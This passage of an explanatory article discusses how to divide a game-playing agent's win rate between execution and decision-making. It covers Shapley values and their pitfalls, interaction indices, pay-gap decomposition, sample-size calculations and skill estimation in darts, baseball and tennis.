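A positive Shapley value also doesn't mean that increasing that factor would help. Kumar and colleagues use a model that gives a person a score of 2 − (x − 1)², where x has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The average score is 0, so for a person with x = 1, who scores 2, x has a Shapley value of +2. But 2 is the highest possible score, so any change in x would lower it. Similarly, AlphaStar agents had lower ratings when trained with an action limit that was either much lower or twice as high.

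These distinctions are easy to miss in practice. Kumar and colleagues cite a study by Kaur and colleagues in which many data scientists misunderstood what a popular Shapley tool measured but still used it to judge whether a model was ready for deployment.

### The axioms don't choose the quantity

The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies its axioms for a given set of results, but someone has to choose the results. Sundararajan and Najmi list several methods that use Shapley values to explain predictions and give very different answers. They conclude that this makes the Shapley value's uniqueness meaningless for explaining predictions.

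Much of the variation comes from how a method treats an absent feature. Some methods average over the training cases that match the features already included. Sundararajan and Najmi show that such a method can credit a feature that the model ignores. In their example, the model ignores x and predicts y². But x is 5 only when y is also 5, so learning that x is 5 reveals the prediction, and x gets half the credit. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that Shapley explanations can rank irrelevant features above relevant ones.

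Sundararajan and Najmi's alternative, Baseline Shapley, replaces an absent feature with a fixed baseline value, so a feature the model doesn't use gets no credit. A four-cell table works the same way, since each factor is either improved or at its baseline. The critics' examples of credit for unused features therefore don't apply to game agents, but the analyst still has to choose a baseline. For a rejected loan applicant, Sundararajan and Najmi suggest a baseline with the same age and other unchangeable features, so that all the credit goes to things the applicant could change.

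Averaging can also make the ranking of two factors depend on the scale. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (Kumar and Chandran, 2021) calculates Shapley values for a two-feature model using its log-odds, its probability and its final yes-or-no decision. The results sometimes differ on which feature matters more, and even on whether a feature helps or hurts. The earlier result that no increasing scale can change which of two factors ranks first applies to four fixed numbers. This method instead averages over the possible values of absent features, and converting numbers before averaging them can give a different order from converting them afterwards.

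The same reversal can happen with a pool of opponents. Suppose the baseline agent wins half its games against each of two opponents.

| | Opponent A | Opponent B | Average win rate | Average Elo lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better execution only | 99% | 50% | 74.5% | 399 |
| Better decisions only | 80% | 80% | 80% | 241 |

Decisions rank first by average win rate, but execution ranks first by average Elo lead. With only two factors, the one that ranks first on a measure also has the higher Shapley value on that measure.

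An analyst can average Shapley values of win rate over opponents, as in the AlphaGo example. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) shows that Shapley values can also be averaged over several baselines. Averaging over opponents also works for Elo if the analyst averages the separate Elo leads, but not if the analyst pools the games first. In the earlier pool of weak and strong opponents, pooling the games gives each improvement a Shapley value of only 93 Elo points instead of 200.

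The 2025 framework by Beechey and colleagues separates three things that a Shapley value could explain about an agent: the action it chooses, the outcome it achieves, and its prediction of that outcome. They argue that earlier work often confused these and never explained outcomes. Their framework makes clear which of the three is being explained, but it divides credit among features of what the agent observes, such as a vehicle's velocity. It can therefore show how much an observed feature matters to the outcome, but not how much of the outcome comes from execution and how much from decisions.

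### Reporting the interaction separately

An analyst can avoid the equal split by reporting the joint term separately. *Technical Note* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes two ways to do this. The interaction index of Grabisch and Roubens measures how much one factor's Shapley value changes when another factor is present instead of absent. With two factors, this is the interaction in the four-cell table. The Shapley-Taylor index uses the same joint term but replaces each factor's Shapley value with the gain that factor produces alone.

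For the invented table, the results are as follows.

| Method | Execution | Decisions | Joint term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 0.375 | 0.475 | – | 0.85 |
| Shapley value with interaction index | 0.375 | 0.475 | −0.45 | 0.40 |
| Shapley-Taylor index | 0.60 | 0.70 | −0.45 | 0.85 |

The numbers in the middle row don't add up to the total gain because each Shapley value already contains half the interaction. They can still be useful side by side, as long as nobody adds them. The Shapley-Taylor numbers add up to the total gain and also distinguish the two opponents at the start of this section. Execution, decisions and the joint term get 1, 1 and −1 against the weak opponent, and 0, 0 and 1 against the strong one.

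With more factors, the equal split can return. Suppose an agent can win only if it has speed, accuracy and good decisions together. A Shapley-Taylor index limited to pairs must still distribute the whole gain, so it gives each of the three pairs 1/3. Only an index with a term for all three factors can assign the gain to their combination. But a full report on five factors would have 31 terms, which is hardly simpler than the original table of results.

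### The same dispute over pay gaps

Economists have had a version of this argument since 1973, when Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder separately published a method for dividing the pay gap between two groups. One part comes from differences in characteristics, such as experience, and the other from differences in how much employers pay for them. Suppose men average 10 years of experience and earn $3 an hour for each year, while women average 6 years and earn $2 for each. Average pay is then $30 for men and $12 for women. (These numbers are invented.)

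| | Women's rate of pay | Men's rate of pay |
|---|---|---|
| Women's experience | $12 | $18 |
| Men's experience | $20 | $30 |

This is another four-cell table. Valued at the women's rate, the difference in experience accounts for $8 of the $18 gap (44%). Valued at the men's rate, it accounts for $12 (67%). The choice of rate matters because people often treat the rest of the gap, $10 or $6, as a measure of discrimination. A three-part version of the method gives $8 for experience, $6 for rates of pay and $4 for the interaction. Using the average of the two rates gives $10 for experience and $8 for rates of pay, which are the Shapley values.

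Asking a specific question can settle the choice without dividing the interaction. If a law raised women's pay rate to the men's rate and left their experience unchanged, women's average pay would rise by $6. If the law instead lowered men's rate to the women's, men's average pay would fall by $10.

*Explaining the "Why"* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses Shapley values to explain changes in business statistics. It describes the hard part as finding a non-arbitrary way to distribute the interaction. In its example, an online service handles 70 requests in one period and 150 in the next. The success rate rises at both of the service's data centres, but the overall rate falls from 71.4% to 66.7% because requests at the less reliable centre increase from 20 to 100.

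Treating the centres' success rates as one player and their request counts as the other gives Shapley values of +7.6 and −12.4 percentage points. Zhou and colleagues instead treat each centre's success count and request count as separate players. This assigns +47.1 points to the less reliable centre's extra successes, −57.1 to its extra requests, and +5.2 to the other centre's extra successes. Both versions add up to the actual fall of 4.8 points. The second produces much larger values mainly because it treats successes and requests as separate causes, even though most of the extra successes came from the extra requests.

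## What can be measured and reported instead?

People who ask how much of a win rate comes from execution often want to know something more specific, such as whether the agent would still win at human speed. Each question below has an answer for a stated opponent, even when the win rate cannot be divided. The last column uses the invented table from the start, with human speed as the execution baseline.

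| Question | Quantity | Answer in the invented table |
|---|---|---|
| Would the agent still win at human speed? | v01 | Yes, 80% of games |
| How much would it lose at human speed? | v11 − v01 | 15 percentage points |
| Did speed alone suffice? | v10 | Yes, if winning 70% of games is enough |
| Does speed make good decisions more useful? | The interaction, in win rate and in Elo | No, −45 percentage points and −258 Elo points |
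| What should the developers improve next? | The gain from improving each factor beyond its present level | Needs new agents |
| How strong an agent could they build under a speed limit? | The win rate of an agent retrained under the limit | Needs a retrained agent |
| How much speed is a better plan worth? | An exchange rate | Needs several levels of speed |

The first two questions call for a removal test, in which a researcher weakens the finished agent's execution and changes nothing else. Jaderberg and colleagues ran one when they halved the accuracy of their Quake III agents. A removal test can't show whether speed alone was enough, because the slowed agent still has its good decisions. Answering that question requires testing an agent with improved execution and baseline decisions.

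Developers choosing what to improve next need to know how much each option would raise the agent's current win rate. If a week's work on speed would raise it from 95% to 96%, and a week's work on planning would raise it to 97%, they should work on planning. The 60 points that speed added to a much weaker agent don't matter for this choice.

Answering any of these questions requires changing the agent. *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (2026), a review of research on tools and skills in language-model agents, argues that researchers should define such a quantity as an intervention, not as a difference between observed groups. For example, if an agent acts fastest in games with large battles, comparing its fast games with its slow ones would mix the effect of speed with the effect of large battles.

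Recorded games can replace the intervention under three conditions. First, acting fast must mean the same thing in the records as in the intervention. Second, among recorded situations that look alike, the choice between fast and slow must be unrelated to anything else that affects the result. Third, both speeds must occur in every situation of interest. If an agent always acts quickly in battle, its records fail the third condition, no matter how many games they contain.

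### A minimum report

A report on execution and decisions should include at least:

- the win rate in each of the four cells, with the number of games and a 95% interval
- what each factor adds when it comes first and when it comes last
- the interaction in percentage points and in Elo points
- the opponents, and how often the agent played each of them
- the baselines for execution and decisions, described precisely enough for someone else to rebuild them
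- whether the agents with weaker execution learned again under the limit

Most of this fits into one sentence. With invented details added to the same four win rates, it could read:

> Against the built-in elite bot on one map, raising the action limit from 5 to 22 per five seconds without retraining increased the win rate from 10% to 70% with the scripted planner and from 80% to 95% with the learned planner. The gain was smaller with the learned planner by 45 ± 3.5 percentage points, or 258 ± 56 Elo points. Each combination of planner and action limit was tested in 1,600 games, and each win rate has a margin of error of at most 2.3 percentage points.

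A reader can use this sentence to calculate how much each factor adds when it is changed first or second, and the Shapley values if they want a single summary.

If the agent played several kinds of opponent, the report should give a separate table for each, because converting an average win rate to Elo introduces an error. If nobody could build one of the four agents, the report should leave its cell empty.

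### Exchange rates

An exchange rate between execution and decisions is the amount of execution that someone must take away to cancel a given gain in decisions. Let W(e, d) be the win rate with execution e and decisions d. If decisions improve from d to d′, the exchange rate is the drop from e to the level e′ at which

W(e′, d′) = W(e, d)

All the combinations of execution and decision quality that give the same win rate form a curve, like a contour line on a map. These curves stay the same when win rate is converted to any increasing scale, such as Elo lead, log-odds or squared win rate, because two agents have equal values on the new scale exactly when their win rates are equal. Only the number attached to each curve changes, as when a map's heights are converted from metres to feet.

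For example, in the model of a plan with n steps, the win rate is q^n, where q is the accuracy per step. The table shows the accuracy per step an agent needs for two win rates.

| Steps in the plan | Accuracy needed to win 50% | Accuracy needed to win 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 87.1% | 97.9% |
| 10 | 93.3% | 99.0% |
| 20 | 96.6% | 99.5% |

If an agent cuts its plan from ten steps to five, its per-step accuracy can fall from q to q² without changing its win rate. The shorter plan therefore offsets a fall in accuracy from 90% to 81%, or from 99% to about 98%. In both cases, halving the plan offsets roughly a doubling of the error rate. Execution's share in this example depended on the scale and the order, but this trade-off depends on neither.

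In the AlphaStar experiments of Vinyals and colleagues, removing guidance from human build orders lowered the agent's rating by roughly as much as cutting its action limit by three quarters. Without the guidance, the agent was rated 1,400 at the standard limit of 22 actions per five seconds. With the guidance, it was rated 1,419 at 5.5 actions and 1,145 at 2.2, and a straight line between those two points reaches 1,400 at about 5.3 actions. It is unclear whether the rating formula uses e or 10, but this doesn't affect the estimate because the choice would scale every rating by the same factor. However, these were separately trained agents, and another set of training runs could give a different figure.

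Extra speed might not make up for the lost guidance at all, because the guided agent became weaker when its speed limit rose above the standard. An exchange rate measured by reducing speed doesn't always hold when speed is added.

Exchange rates also depend on the opponents. In the earlier example of attackers and builders, the agent with both improvements won 70% of games against each. Suppose equal steps in execution add equal numbers of percentage points. Against attackers, better decisions add 10 points and better execution adds 40, so removing a quarter of the execution improvement cancels the gain from decisions. Against builders, better decisions add 40 points and better execution adds 10, so even removing the whole execution improvement does not cancel the gain from decisions. The agent would still win 60% of games, compared with 30% if it kept the better execution but lost the better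 decisions.

Opponents who differ only in strength don't cause this problem. If a single rating describes each player correctly, two agents that do equally well against one opponent have the same rating and do equally well against every other opponent. The exchange rate is then the same whether the opponents are weak, strong or mixed, although measuring it takes many more games when win rates are close to 0% or 100%.

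### How many games are needed?

If a player's true win rate is p, the measured win rate over n independent games without draws has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. Near 50%, this is 0.25/n. The interaction combines four measured win rates, and their variances add whether the formula adds or subtracts the win rates themselves. Its standard error is therefore

√(4 × 0.25/n) = 1/√n

The difference between two cells' win rates has a standard error of √(2 × 0.25/n), or about 0.71/√n, where n is the number of games per cell. Estimating an interaction with the same precision takes twice as many cells, with twice as many games in each.

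| Standard error | Games per cell for a difference | Games per cell for an interaction | Total games for an interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percentage points | 200 | 400 | 1,600 |
| 2.5 percentage points | 800 | 1,600 | 6,400 |
| 1 percentage point | 5,000 | 10,000 | 40,000 |

A standard error of 2.5 points gives a 95% interval of about ±5 points. With 1,600 games per cell, an experiment has about an 80% chance of detecting a true interaction of 7 points at the usual 5% significance level. It would usually miss an interaction of 3 points.

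When win rates are close to 0% or 100%, estimates of the interaction are more precise in percentage points but less precise in Elo. With 1,600 games, the standard error of the Elo lead is 9 points at a 50% win rate and 44 points at 99%. An experimenter who wants the Elo interaction should therefore look for opponents against whom none of the four agents wins or loses nearly every game.

Starting all four agents from the same maps and positions can reduce the number of games needed. If the results of every pair of agents then have a correlation of 0.2, the experiment needs a fifth fewer games for the same precision. Repeated games against the same few people can reduce precision, because those games aren't independent.

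Differences between training runs also reduce precision. Suppose the win rates of identically trained agents have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points across runs. If each of the four agents is trained separately and only once, this variation alone gives the interaction a standard error of 6 points, even after a million games. Training each one five times would reduce it to 2.7 points.

### Why recorded play may not be enough

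Execution and decisions are hard to estimate separately when an analyst can't change the player and has only recordings, because a recording usually contains the action the player carried out but not the one they intended. In *That was not what I was aiming at!* (2024), a throwing experiment in which the researchers knew each intended target, on average about half of participants' valid throws hit a different target.

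Suppose a player's darts land around treble 19 with a standard deviation of 40 millimetres in each direction. The player may be a clumsy expert who aims at treble 19 every time. But a player whose throwing error has a standard deviation of only 20 millimetres would leave the same pattern if their aim varied around treble 19 with a standard deviation of about 35 millimetres, because 20² + 35² is about 40². If both the aims and the errors follow bell-shaped distributions, we cannot tell the two players apart from any number of throws at the same board.

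*Execution Skill Estimation* (Archibald and Nieves-Rivera, 2018) gives the extreme case of a player who chooses every target at random. In that case, nobody can tell from the executed actions how much of the scatter comes from poor execution.

Researchers who study their own agent can often avoid this problem by logging each intended action before any error changes it. The standard deviation of the differences between intended and executed actions then measures execution directly. Researchers can't do this for people, or for programs they can only watch.

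Archibald and Nieves-Rivera's first method assumed that the player makes perfect decisions. It calculated the average reward a perfect decision-maker would earn at each possible level of accuracy, then found the level that matched the player's actual average. If the player chooses badly, this method counts the bad choices as inaccuracy. *Bayesian Execution Skill Estimation* (Archibald and Nieves-Rivera, 2019) describes a later method that uses the positions of the executed actions instead of the rewards. In a simplified one-dimensional version of darts, it needed about a hundredth as many observations when the player chose perfectly. For players who choose less well, the analyst has to list the likely targets in advance.

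### Estimating both skills together

*Estimating Agent Skill in Continuous Action Domains* (Archibald and Nieves-Rivera, 2024) drops the assumption of perfect decisions and estimates execution and decision-making skill together. The method works because the best target changes. In the paper's version of darts, the numbers on the board are shuffled before each throw. An agent that chooses targets well but throws inaccurately still lands its darts loosely around each new best target, whereas the landing spots of an agent that chooses at random are unrelated to it.

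The method considers many pairs of an execution error σ and a decision skill λ. For each pair, it assumes that the player aims at target t with probability

P(t | σ, λ) = e^(λV(t, σ)) / sum over all targets t′ of e^(λV(t′, σ))

Here V(t, σ) is the average reward for aiming at t with error σ. When λ is 0, the player aims at random, and when λ is very large, the player almost always picks the best target. With two targets, worth 10 and 12 points on average, a player with λ = 1 picks the better one 88% of the time.

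The player's dart then lands at x with probability density

P(x | σ, λ) = sum over all targets t of P(t | σ, λ) × P(x | t, σ)

where P(x | t, σ) is a bell-shaped distribution centred on t. After each throw, the method multiplies the current probability of every pair by this number and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The final estimates are averages over all the pairs, weighted by their probabilities.

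Keeping the pairs together matters because a stray dart could come from a bad choice or a bad throw. Archibald and Nieves-Rivera also tried a version that stored separate probabilities for execution and decisions. After 1,000 throws by simulated players who chose targets by the formula above, its root-mean-square error in estimating σ was 26 millimetres, compared with 5.7 millimetres for the joint method.

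The joint method was much less reliable for decisions. The table gives its typical errors after 1,000 throws by players whose σ ranged from 3 to 150.5 millimetres. Decision skill runs from 0% (no better than random aiming) to 100% (always choosing the best target).

| How the simulated player chose | Typical error in σ | Typical error in decision skill |
|---|---|---|
| Always the best target | 5.1 mm | 5 percentage points |
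| By the formula above | 5.7 mm | 35 percentage points |
| Sometimes the best target, otherwise at random | 7.2 mm | 21 percentage points |
| Deliberately far from the best target | 14.9 mm | 19 percentage points |

An error of 35 points is very large, since guessing 50% for everyone would give a typical error of 29 points if the players' true decision skills were spread evenly from 0% to 100%. The estimates were worst for inaccurate players, and with errors above 100 millimetres the method couldn't put players in roughly the right order. One reason is that a very inaccurate player scores about the same wherever they aim, so their results contain little evidence about their choices. In a solo game where players count down from 201 to exactly zero, the typical error for players who followed the formula was only 9 points.

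The method also assumes that a player's errors have no consistent direction, have the same spread for every target and don't change over time, and that the player knows how large the errors are. Real players may break these assumptions. For example, the accuracy of the darts professionals Haugh and Wang studied varied between targets.

### Baseball pitchers

Archibald and Nieves-Rivera applied the joint method to 20 Major League Baseball pitchers from the 2021 season, the ten with the fewest walks per inning and the ten with the most. A pitcher tries to throw the ball past a batter, and a walk is the free advance to first base that the batter gets when too many pitches land outside an area called the strike zone. The rewards came from a model that predicts the value of each pitch location against a particular batter.

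The estimated errors ranged from 20 to 22 centimetres in the low-walk group and from 23 to 30 in the high-walk group, so the method separated the groups perfectly. This was an easy test, because the groups came from opposite ends of the ranking. The 2018 method, which assumes perfect decisions, did too, so the test gives no evidence that estimating both skills together helped.

All 20 estimates of decision skill fell between 86% and 98.5%. The two pitchers with the worst estimated accuracy, Tanner Scott and Jake Diekman, were among the top three for decisions. They may choose better targets to make up for their inaccuracy, or the method may overestimate their errors and so overestimate their decision skill. Archibald and Nieves-Rivera know of no baseball statistic that could be used to check the decision estimates.

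*Approximate Estimation of High-dimension Execution Skill for Dynamic Agents in Continuous Domains* (Nieves-Rivera and Archibald, 2024) presents a newer method that allows errors to differ in size between the horizontal and vertical directions and to change over time. The method starts with 1,000 random skill profiles. As more throws are observed, it copies the profiles that best fit the results and changes each copy slightly. After 100 simulated throws, the average distance between the estimated and true error distributions, where zero is a perfect match, was between 1 and 2 for the new method and between about 9 and 15 for the older one. The two methods did about equally well when the true errors were nearly symmetric. When a player's accuracy changed gradually, the new method's estimation error kept growing.

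The two methods give very different estimates for real pitchers. If Jacob deGrom aimed a fastball at the middle of the strike zone, the estimates imply that he would hit the zone 54% of the time under the older method and 98% under the newer one. For Scott, the figures are 41% and 90%. Nobody knows where the pitchers were aiming, so it's impossible to tell from the recordings which method is closer to the truth.

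### Asking players where they aim

Researchers can ask players about their targets, though this may not solve the problem. Sandholtz, Hanson and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Stated, Realized, and Optimal Aiming Strategies for the Tennis Serve*. Eight college players chose what they thought were their best targets, and an assistant marked the targets on the court with tape. The players then hit 567 serves.

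The serves often didn't centre on the marked targets. Sandholtz and colleagues compared the centre of the serves with the target for every combination of player, first or second serve, and region of the court. In 56 of the 64 combinations, the centre of the serves was farther inside the sideline or centre line than the target. Among those 56, the average gap was 0.37 metres on first serves and 0.56 metres on second serves, although every player had said his targets would stay the same for both.

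The same serves can therefore support two different descriptions of the players. If they were aiming at the tape, they chose overly risky targets and consistently missed in one direction. If they were aiming at the centre of their serves, they chose fairly well and missed in no particular direction. Sandholtz and colleagues also calculated the best target given each player's accuracy. It clearly differed from the stated target in 56 of the 64 combinations, but from the centre of the serves in only 17.

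They suggest that players may have chosen ambitious targets to impress the coach and teammates who were watching. Experienced players may also aim partly by habit and be unable to describe accurately what they do. The calculation of the best targets relies on results from professional matches, so it may not fit college players exactly.

In team sports, researchers must also decide which actions count as strategy. *Leveraging expected action value to measure on-court decision-making skills in basketball* (2025) uses tracking data to estimate how much of a team's performance comes from creating scoring opportunities, which it counts as strategy, and how much comes from converting them, which it counts as execution. But creating opportunities also requires accurate passing, so this method would count some execution as strategy.

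Even perfect estimates of a player's execution and decision quality wouldn't be enough to work out how much each contributes to the win rate. An analyst would also need to know how often the player would win with different levels of these skills. A computer can calculate this for darts, but for StarCraft, researchers have to build agents with those skill levels and run the games.
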